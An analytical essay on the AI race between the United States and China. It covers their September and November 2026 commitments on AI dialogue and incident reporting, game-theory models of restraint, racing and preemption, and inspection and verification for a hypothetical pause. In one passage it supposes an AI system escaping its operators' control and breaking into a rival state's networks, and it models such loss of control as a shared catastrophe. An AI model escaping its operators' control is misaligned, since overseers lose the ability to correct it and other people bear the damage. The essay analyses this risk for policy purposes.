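# How AI races between rival states affect treaty compliance and the threshold for military action

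## The AI race between states and what they have agreed

In an AI race between states, governments compete to obtain more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, or to obtain it sooner, because they expect it to bring military and economic power. The United States and China are the leading competitors. Their rivalry bears on two decisions that governments also faced with earlier weapons: whether to keep an agreement that limits what they may build, and whether to use force against a rival that seems about to pull ahead. The first decision is still hypothetical for AI because, as of early December 2026, the two countries have agreed to discuss the technology and warn each other of serious incidents, but have not agreed to limit its development.

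### What the states are competing for

Donald Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins." China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". The political scientist Erica Lonergan quotes both in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), but the military uses she lists are less dramatic than the slogans. They include faster intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, suggested targets, machines that manoeuvre on their own and routine office work. These advantages matter in a war, but a state that acquires them a year late can still catch up.

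Others think that AI may come to far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is the usual meaning of superintelligence. They think the first state to have it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, and to keep that position. Nobody has shown that such a lead is attainable, but how much a government will risk depends on what its leaders believe. Leaders who expect AI to bring a series of useful military improvements would see second place as a nuisance, while those who expect a decisive advantage would see that it could be permanent.

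Since September 2026 the US government has called all AI, including chatbots, "super intelligence", or SI. An American text about "SI incidents" therefore covers incidents with any AI system, not only superintelligent ones.

The American lead in publicly available models is short. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more to a defence ministry than an average over many tests.

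Both figures exclude models that the laboratories have not released. Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), reported on 24 November that the two American companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems whether released or not, is therefore probably more than three months ahead of China's published models. Chinese laboratories may hold back models too, and the size of the real gap is not public, so each government has to guess it.

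US officials describe a much wider gap in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200, the firm's second-tier AI chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while trying to build their own, and were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent was defending his government's export policy, so his estimate may overstate the lag. Even if China is years behind in chips, it could be only months behind in models, because a laboratory can use more of a weaker chip or rent better ones abroad. The US Commerce Department is evidently worried about renting, as on 16 November it tightened the rules on overseas data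 centres where Chinese entities hire computing power.

Governments have come to treat AI laboratories as national assets because private companies build the leading American models, and a state whose companies fall behind has no state-built models to use instead. Bessent called the technological lead of US laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks. Because the developers are private, a treaty on AI would have to bind firms that never signed it, and a government hoping to slow its rival by force or sabotage would have to target commercial property.

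### Terms from arms control and game theory

Arms control ordinarily means an agreement between rivals that limits which weapons they may have or what they may do with them. Compliance means doing what the agreement requires. The requirement has to be precise enough to violate, as a ceiling on the number of chips in a data centre is, but a promise to "exchange views" is almost impossible to violate. Breakout is a secret or sudden advance past the agreement's limits. Under a ceiling on compute, for instance, a state might use an undeclared data centre to train a larger model than the agreement allows.

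Force against a rival can be preventive or preemptive, depending on when the attacker expects the danger to arrive. Preventive force is used when no attack is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon but Israel feared that it would one day build one. Preemptive force is used in the belief that the rival is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, though historians still dispute whether Egypt would have attacked. Many international lawyers accept force against a truly imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a distant one. Fear of losing an AI race is mostly a preventive motive, because it concerns what a rival could do once it has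 pulled ahead.

This section also uses three terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In an equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing course alone, though the outcome may be good for neither.

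In a hypothetical example, two states have agreed on a limit. Each values mutual compliance at 3 and mutual cheating at 2; a state that cheats alone gets 4, and one that complies alone gets 1. Cheating is the best reply to compliance, since 4 is more than 3, and also to cheating, since 2 is more than 1. The only equilibrium is therefore that both cheat, although both would prefer that neither did. If inspections improve enough that cheating alone is worth only 2.5, compliance becomes the best reply to compliance, while cheating remains the best reply to cheating. Mutual compliance and mutual cheating are then both equilibria, and the agreement can survive if each state expects the other to keep it.

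### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The oldest of the current commitments dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only that decision. Both states remain free to use AI in the warning systems, intelligence reports and conventional operations that would shape it, and the commitment gives neither a way to check on the other. Lonergan sees risk even if neither state ever gives a machine control over nuclear weapons, because both are building AI into their military capabilities and decision-making.

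Nearly two years later the subject returned by way of trade diplomacy. In September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and US officials proposed a dialogue through which each side would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion in that round of trade consultations as the first under their trade mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. (American and Chinese officials had already held separate AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.)

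Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments then announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, differ slightly. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and set the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and set the exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new American term, which makes the difference in names odd.

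The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts considered its new working groups useful for keeping disputes from escalating. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

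The incident channel lacks most of the details it needs to work. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had defined which incidents were serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements by 17 November, two days before the leaders met again, still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If each state decides for itself what counts as an incident, neither can tell whether the other is silent because there was no accident or because it preferred to hide one.

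Chinese commentary shows that people in Beijing had noticed the problem. 玉渊谭天, an account run by China's state broadcaster, set out a possible agenda for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"). It cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up concrete questions in the next round. The account suggested that they first agree on what a "major risk" is and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a state must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if it fails to. Setting consequences for failing to report would make reporting an obligation that states could comply with, rather than a courtesy. The American agenda was looser. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay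 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up the alert channel.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip restrictions. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control. In the Chinese readout, published in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI. The readout presents this as Xi's view of what the two countries should do, whereas the agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the relationship as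 a whole.

Bessent gave a stronger account the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If both governments keep to this agreement, it extends the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to military force in general. But the Chinese readout mentions no such agreement, only Xi's general wish for human control, and Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails". That phrase appears in neither the Chinese readout nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks, so the article is not enough evidence to conclude that the leaders agreed on any rule.

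It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no session, and neither does Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks afterwards. In a 24 November Caixin article on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so Washington may count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. Neither government is known to have published a definition of an incident, a reporting deadline or a shared testing method as a result of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have tariffs to discuss.

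### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan, writing before Shenzhen, argued that the September arrangements are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, and they are meant to reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation. In Lonergan's view, the arrangements would not restrain AI development in either country or alter the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. The Cold War model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It did not remove missiles from either arsenal, but it gave the leaders a quick way to explain themselves.

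Lonergan's substantive point holds whatever the agreement is called. No state can break out of an agreement that sets no limits, and such an agreement doesn't change what a state gains by racing. A government that thought in August that it had to build faster than its rival had the same reason to think so in October. The label could be disputed, because Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), defined arms control broadly enough to include any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely or less destructive. A working incident channel would qualify.

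The measures could matter more for the decision to use force. If an AI system in one country escaped its operators' control and broke into networks in the other, the victim would have to judge, perhaps within hours, whether this was an accident or the start of an attack. A prompt and credible warning could stop it from retaliating by mistake. Bessent said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. The channel would help much less if a state were considering a preventive attack because it correctly saw its rival pulling ahead, since there would be no misunderstanding for a hotline call to correct.

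The commitment that Bessent reported from Shenzhen fits Lonergan's category less neatly, because a rule against launching major operations without a human does forbid something. So does the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But both restrict how a state may use AI, not how capable its AI may become, and neither gives either government a way to check whether the other has complied. Researchers have proposed inspections of chips and data centres that would begin to make such checks possible, but the September arrangements include none.

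## Whether restraint pays when a rival may race

If the United States and China went beyond dialogue and agreed not to build AI above some level of capability, each government would have to decide whether to comply without being sure that the other was complying. Researchers who have modelled this choice disagree about what a rational government would do. Much of the disagreement is about whether a state that holds back makes a catastrophe less likely or merely leaves its rival to cause it.

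### Three versions of the same game

In a simple game, two states each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that races alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If both race, they spend heavily and neither gets ahead, so each gets 1. These numbers are invented for illustration. The table gives one state's payoffs in three versions of the game, and the other state's are the same with the roles swapped.

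| This state | Its rival | No catastrophe | 20% risk if anyone races | 15% risk with one racer, 30% with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −1.2 | −2.3 |

Without the possibility of a catastrophe, each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), just as cheating was the best choice in the earlier example of a limit without good inspections. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does.

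Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that it would benefit a rival. Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *The Selfish Moratorium*, quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They reply that racing is not always the dominant strategy and that self-interest favours a moratorium under certain conditions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other, a bleaker result than racing alone.

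The model can also include a catastrophe that would hurt both states equally, such as an AI system escaping human control. If it happens, each state gets −10 instead of its usual payoff. The probability of catastrophe is *r* whenever at least one state races. A lone racer then expects 5(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, which is 5 − 15*r*. That falls below 3, the value of mutual restraint, once *r* exceeds 2/15, or about 13%. Above that level, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too.

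A state that expects its rival to race, however, still does best by racing. It expects −10*r* if it holds back and (1 − *r*) − 10*r* if it races. The expected loss from catastrophe is 10*r* either way, so racing is better by 1 − *r*, and would be even if the catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000 instead of 10. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. Their "stag" is partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other.

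In a trust dilemma, a government has to estimate how likely its rival is to hold back. In this example, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, restraint is the better choice if that probability is at least 44%. A government that estimated it at 30% would race, even though it would prefer that both sides held back.

The last column of the table differs only in that the danger grows with the number of racers. If its rival races, a state now expects −1.5 from holding back and −2.3 from racing. If its rival holds back, it expects 3 from holding back and 2.75 from racing. Restraint is the better choice in both cases, so a government would not need to trust its rival at all.

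If one racer creates a 15% risk of catastrophe, a second must raise the total to about 23% before a state does better by holding back against a rival that races. That is plausible, since two independent projects with a 15% risk each would together create a risk of about 28%. But if the race ends when the first project succeeds, the loser's system can't cause a catastrophe, and a second racer adds danger only by making the winner hurry.

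It is awkward to base an agreement on a danger that comes mostly from hurry, because a state racing alone has no need to hurry. If the risk is 5% with one racer and stays at 30% with two, a state should hold back if its rival races (−0.5 against −2.3) but race if its rival holds back (4.25 against 3). This is the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. Unless the states choose at random, one races and the other holds back in every equilibrium. Each government would therefore want to commit early and visibly to racing so that the other gives way.

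### The argument that a race defeats its own purpose

In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to such proposals by examining what else follows from two assumptions that advocates of racing need. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

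Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race could easily start a war. A nuclear-armed rival would see that its ability to retaliate was about to become worthless, and it might attack the data centres before the project was complete. They see only three ways for the racing state to avoid this danger. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there is nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity and construction. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, but then the two are so close that neither has a lead that would give it time to work on safety. Good security does not solve the problem either, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the research has more reason to use force.

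A state that gets through all this and builds the system then has to control something that, by assumption, could defeat any army. Only a very sudden leap in capability could give one state such an advantage, because rivals would match a gradual improvement or interfere with it. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the state does keep control, the few people who control the system have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so a government that raced to protect liberal democracy from Chinese authoritarianism might end democracy at home.

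Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers are in a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. (Read by the usual convention, their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text describes this ordering.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is even an 11% chance that its rival will, so they think verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect. The worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less assurance a state needs. But the 11% depends on the payoffs they chose, just as the 44% above depends on different ones.

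They also describe a case in which a rational government races anyway. The United States is 90% sure that it could control a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of disaster. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction. It therefore builds, because the 10% risk from building is lower than the 20% risk from holding back. An agreement would reverse that decision if the United States trusted it enough to put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, even if it still thought AI was just as dangerous and a Chinese victory just as bad.

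The argument is weakest in its treatment of a state that races alone. Katzke and Futerman value racing alone at 2, far below mutual restraint, because they expect the three dangers to apply in that case too. A rival that had stopped its own project might still attack, but the lone racer would no longer be under pressure to skimp on safety, which would remove some of the risk of losing control. The concentration of power would harm citizens, but the leaders who decide whether to race would hold that power and might find it attractive. If they valued a lone victory at more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

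Katzke and Futerman also limit their claim to superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. A government that expects AI to bring only a series of useful military improvements has less to fear from a race, so their argument gives it less reason to stop.

The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the week of the Shenzhen summit, that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy such systems. The case for restraint needs this addition because, in a trust dilemma, each state controls only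 its own restraint and will hold back only if it has grounds to believe that its rival will too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that condition but thinks a pact could meet it without trust, through shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In this model, two states are close to having AGI and each must decide whether to deploy it first. The system is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state *D*. The state that comes second gets a share *S* of the benefits, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

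Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The payoffs from leading and following include the same term for the disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*. The term cancels when a state compares the two, so leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), regardless of the size of the disaster. The size does affect whether deployment is worth more than nothing, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). Between the two thresholds is what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state deploys the system although it expects a net loss from doing so.

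For example, let *I* be 1, let the chance of safety be 80%, and let the winner take everything. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, a state wants to deploy first once the system is worth more than 1.25, but deployment is a good bet only above 26.25. If the loss would be 1,000, the higher threshold rises to 251.25 while the lower one stays at 1.25. A worse disaster therefore enlarges the suicide region without delaying deployment.

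Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that refrains from a first strike survives, an outcome Tan values at about zero. Striking is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*, where *π* is now the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. This threshold rises with the destructiveness of a nuclear war, which is why mutually assured destruction deters. In a shorter version for the Lowy Institute, Tan writes that in the AGI race such destruction becomes "merely a baseline condition".

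When the winner takes everything, the nuclear threshold has the same formula as the AGI threshold for a good bet. The contrast therefore comes entirely from what Tan assumes happens when a state waits. Waiting avoids the disaster in the nuclear case, but in the AGI case the rival deploys instead and the disaster is just as likely. The 20% column of the invented game above shares this feature of the AGI case, and there a state facing a racer gains 1 − *r* by racing no matter how bad the catastrophe is.

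Tan assumes that the follower deploys on the same date as the leader, and so faces the same risk. That assumption can be challenged. In Tan's model, the chance of safety rises with research time according to *π* = 1 − e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the speed of learning. If *λ* is 0.2 a year, the chance is 63% after five years and 80% after eight. If one state's restraint led its rival to deploy after eight years instead of five, the risk of disaster would fall by about 17 percentage points. With *D* at 1,000, that alone would make waiting worth about 166. The size of the disaster would then matter again, and a larger disaster would strengthen the case for waiting.

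A government has more reason to race if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%. Going first then lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 when *D* is 1,000. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Each government can believe that it is the more careful one, and then the more both fear AI, the sooner each wants to deploy. Tan's headline result, that the size of the disaster has no effect, is fragile because it holds only if the two probabilities are exactly equal.

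The result is much less sensitive to how much the winner takes. If the follower keeps 30% of the benefits, the threshold for deploying first rises only from 1.25 to about 3. The follower's share has to be nearly half (49% when the loss from a disaster is 100) for the threshold to reach the level that would be best for both states together. Tan suggests that a treaty could promise such a share, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to hand it over, and the loser would know this in advance. Tan's other remedy, a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system, would need an authority that could hold a superpower's money against its will.

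Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race, because it would only make governments raise their estimate of *D*. But it might also make them lower their estimate of *π*, which does raise the threshold, since a system that fails brings no prize. If their estimate of *π* fell from 80% to 40%, the threshold would double. Doubling it might still make little difference if the prize were enormous.

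As evidence, Tan points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. That fits the model, but it would also fit an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between governments that did not believe the warnings.

In RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference between the two results to timing. The RAND model describes states that have not begun to race, while Tan's describes a race in which each state takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Tan argues convincingly that fear of a shared disaster will not by itself stop a race already under way, but this does not show that an agreement could not prevent one.

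Tan allows an exception that narrows the gap between the two camps. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, a state could stop worrying about coming second and weigh the disaster properly. Tan expects this reassurance to end when both states get close to AGI. A state that sees that its rival is about to deploy might then rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### What each state knows about the other's progress

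Tan's last point suggests that better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out when this happens. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When *e* is at its maximum of 1, a team dislikes a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

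In one example, enmity is at its maximum and everyone knows the leading team is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up will cut its own to just under 0.5 and win, because it prefers a nearly 50% chance of success to a rival's victory. The leader foresees this and lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up can no longer gain by undercutting it. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the risk of disaster is highest when the lead is small and enmity is high.

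Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk of disaster over all the leads that chance might produce. For two teams with maximum enmity and *μ* set at 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if both capabilities are public. They called this the curse of too much information. Secrecy between rivals is not always safer, though. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both are public.

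In that model the team with the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so a state with a lower score can still win. A number *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead matters. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1, and 95% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

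Learning how capable a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. If they discover they are close, they cut precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publicly known capabilities are less dangerous than private ones, unless a small lead can decide the race.

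The Manhattan Project shows the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and asked for more time for calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the US government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Germany was far behind. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support the research, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

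Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. They found that the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. A state that slows down to be careful lowers its own chance of winning, while its rival shares the benefit, so both take too little care. In the three-version game above, by contrast, a second racer that adds danger of its own is a reason to hold back. The results differ because states in that game can stay out of the race, while those in the Emery-Xu model can choose only how much care to take. An agreement not to race could therefore work even if promises to race carefully would not.

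Not every model finds that close races are the most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a lagging state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A capable laggard in a highly hostile rivalry may instead cut corners to gamble for an advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap makes the race riskier when hostility is high and safer when it is low. An agreement may still be most valuable in a close race. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that a close race is the time for a truce, since cooperation could help both superpowers get transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. Their reasoning is sound if both governments want to preserve that balance, but a government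 that wants to overturn it has the most to gain from cheating when the two are level.

The United States and China fall between the cases these models describe. Both governments can see from benchmark scores that China's best published model is only months behind, but laboratories' unreleased systems are largely private information. If AI brings gradual military gains, decisiveness is low and both states would probably be safer knowing more about each other's capabilities. If their leaders believe that a lead of a few months could be decisive, a report that the two are level could be the most dangerous information either receives. Treaty inspectors would then do better to report only whether each state is below the agreed limit, not how close it is to its rival.

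## Cheating, detection and the time left to respond

Inspections that miss some violations can still give a government reason to expect restraint from its rival, because a rival that may get caught has less to gain from cheating. How good the inspections must be depends on how much the rival could gain by cheating and how quickly a breakout would become decisive.

### When cheating is a bad bet

Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced inspection games in the early 1960s to study how the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor their arms control agreements, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). In these games, one player has promised to follow a rule it would profit from breaking, and the other checks for violations but cannot check everything. Theorists have since applied the same mathematics to auditing, customs control and ticket inspection on trains.

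The payoffs in Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, lead to a simple condition for keeping an agreement. Complying is worth 0 to the inspected state. Cheating brings it a gain *G* if inspectors miss the violation or find it too late, and costs it a penalty *P* if they catch it in time. If *p* is the chance that they catch it in time, cheating is worth on average:

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pP*

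This is below 0, so the state does better to comply, when *p* is greater than *G* / (*G* + *P*).

If *G* is 10 and *P* is 5, the chance of timely detection has to exceed 67%. Doubling the penalty would lower the threshold to 50%. Krass took up the question of how much verification is enough in a 1985 study of arms control, and this calculation is one way to answer it. The answer depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. If they thought a successful breakout would bring a decisive strategic advantage worth 1,000, and the penalty stayed at 5, inspectors would have to catch 99.5% of violations in time.

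False alarms make compliance less attractive, because a state may be accused even if it has complied. Suppose this happens to a compliant state 20% of the time and lowers its payoff by 2. Compliance then has an expected payoff of −0.4, and the threshold rises from 67% to 69%. The effect would be much larger if a single false alarm could end the agreement.

Inspectors who can make only a few visits also have to keep their timing secret. Avenhaus and Krieger analysed a case with two periods and one inspection. If the inspector always came in the second period, the other side would cheat in the first. Assuming there are no false alarms, the inspector does best to choose the period at random, which gives at most a 50% chance of catching a violation in time. That isn't enough when *G* is 10 and *P* is 5. Two random visits in three periods would give 67%, which is exactly the threshold.

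### Detection in time

While negotiating a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s, the American negotiator Paul Nitze said that "effective verification" meant the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of cheating. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes his definition. Inspection theorists call the deadline for detection the "critical time". *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines it as the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives.

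The response window is the time a state has to act before its rival's breakout from an AI agreement becomes decisive. Within this window, the state has to find signs of the breakout, check that the evidence is sound and restart its own programme. If inspectors were certain to find an undeclared data centre after 13 months but never sooner, they would not deter a breakout that needed only 12.

Suppose inspectors have a 15% chance each month of detecting a breakout. The chance that they miss it for *w* months in a row is 0.85 to the power of *w*. Over 12 months they catch about 86% of breakouts, well above the 67% in the example, and the average payoff from cheating is −2.9. Over 5.74 months they catch only about 61%, and the average payoff is +0.9. The inspections no longer deter cheating, although the monthly chance of detection is the same. Cheating pays off on average when the window is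 shorter than about 6.8 months.

This arithmetic assumes that each month brings an independent chance of detection, which may be too optimistic, because a site that escapes notice in January may escape it in February for the same reason. If half of all secret sites were impossible to find and inspectors had a 30% monthly chance of finding each of the rest, the average chance of detection in the first month would still be 15%. But inspectors would catch only 49% of breakouts within a year and never more than half, so no window would be long enough.

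### Why the window shrinks during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the window falls from 12 months to 5.74 months in two years, even though both states comply. The two states, one six months ahead of the other, agree to stop making their AI more capable. They continue safety research and keep adding chips, so each state's compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each state's capacity for research doubles every year.

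If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but contributes less as the gap closes, so the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own research.

A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

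*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. Dividing *T* by the original lead gives (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*. When diffusion supplies 80% of progress, *u* is 4 and the result is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months. Gan's full model, in which the follower's research speeds up along the way, uses the same 12 months as its starting point.

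If the follower complies for a year before it cheats, the gap and the help it gets from diffusion are the same as before, but it has four times as many chips. Its own research is therefore twice as fast, and it catches up in 8.61 months. A treaty that required detection within a year would fail here, because inspectors could meet the standard by finding the breakout after ten months and still be too late.

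The table compares Gan's catch-up times with the invented 15% example. The last column shows how much monitoring Gan's own example requires, measured as the average number of times a month inspectors would find a continuing breakout.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Caught in time at 15% a month (67% needed) | Monitoring needed in Gan's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 86% | 0.0319 |
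| 6 | 10.25 | 81% | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 75% | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 68% | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 61% | 0.0667 |

### How long both states will pay for inspection

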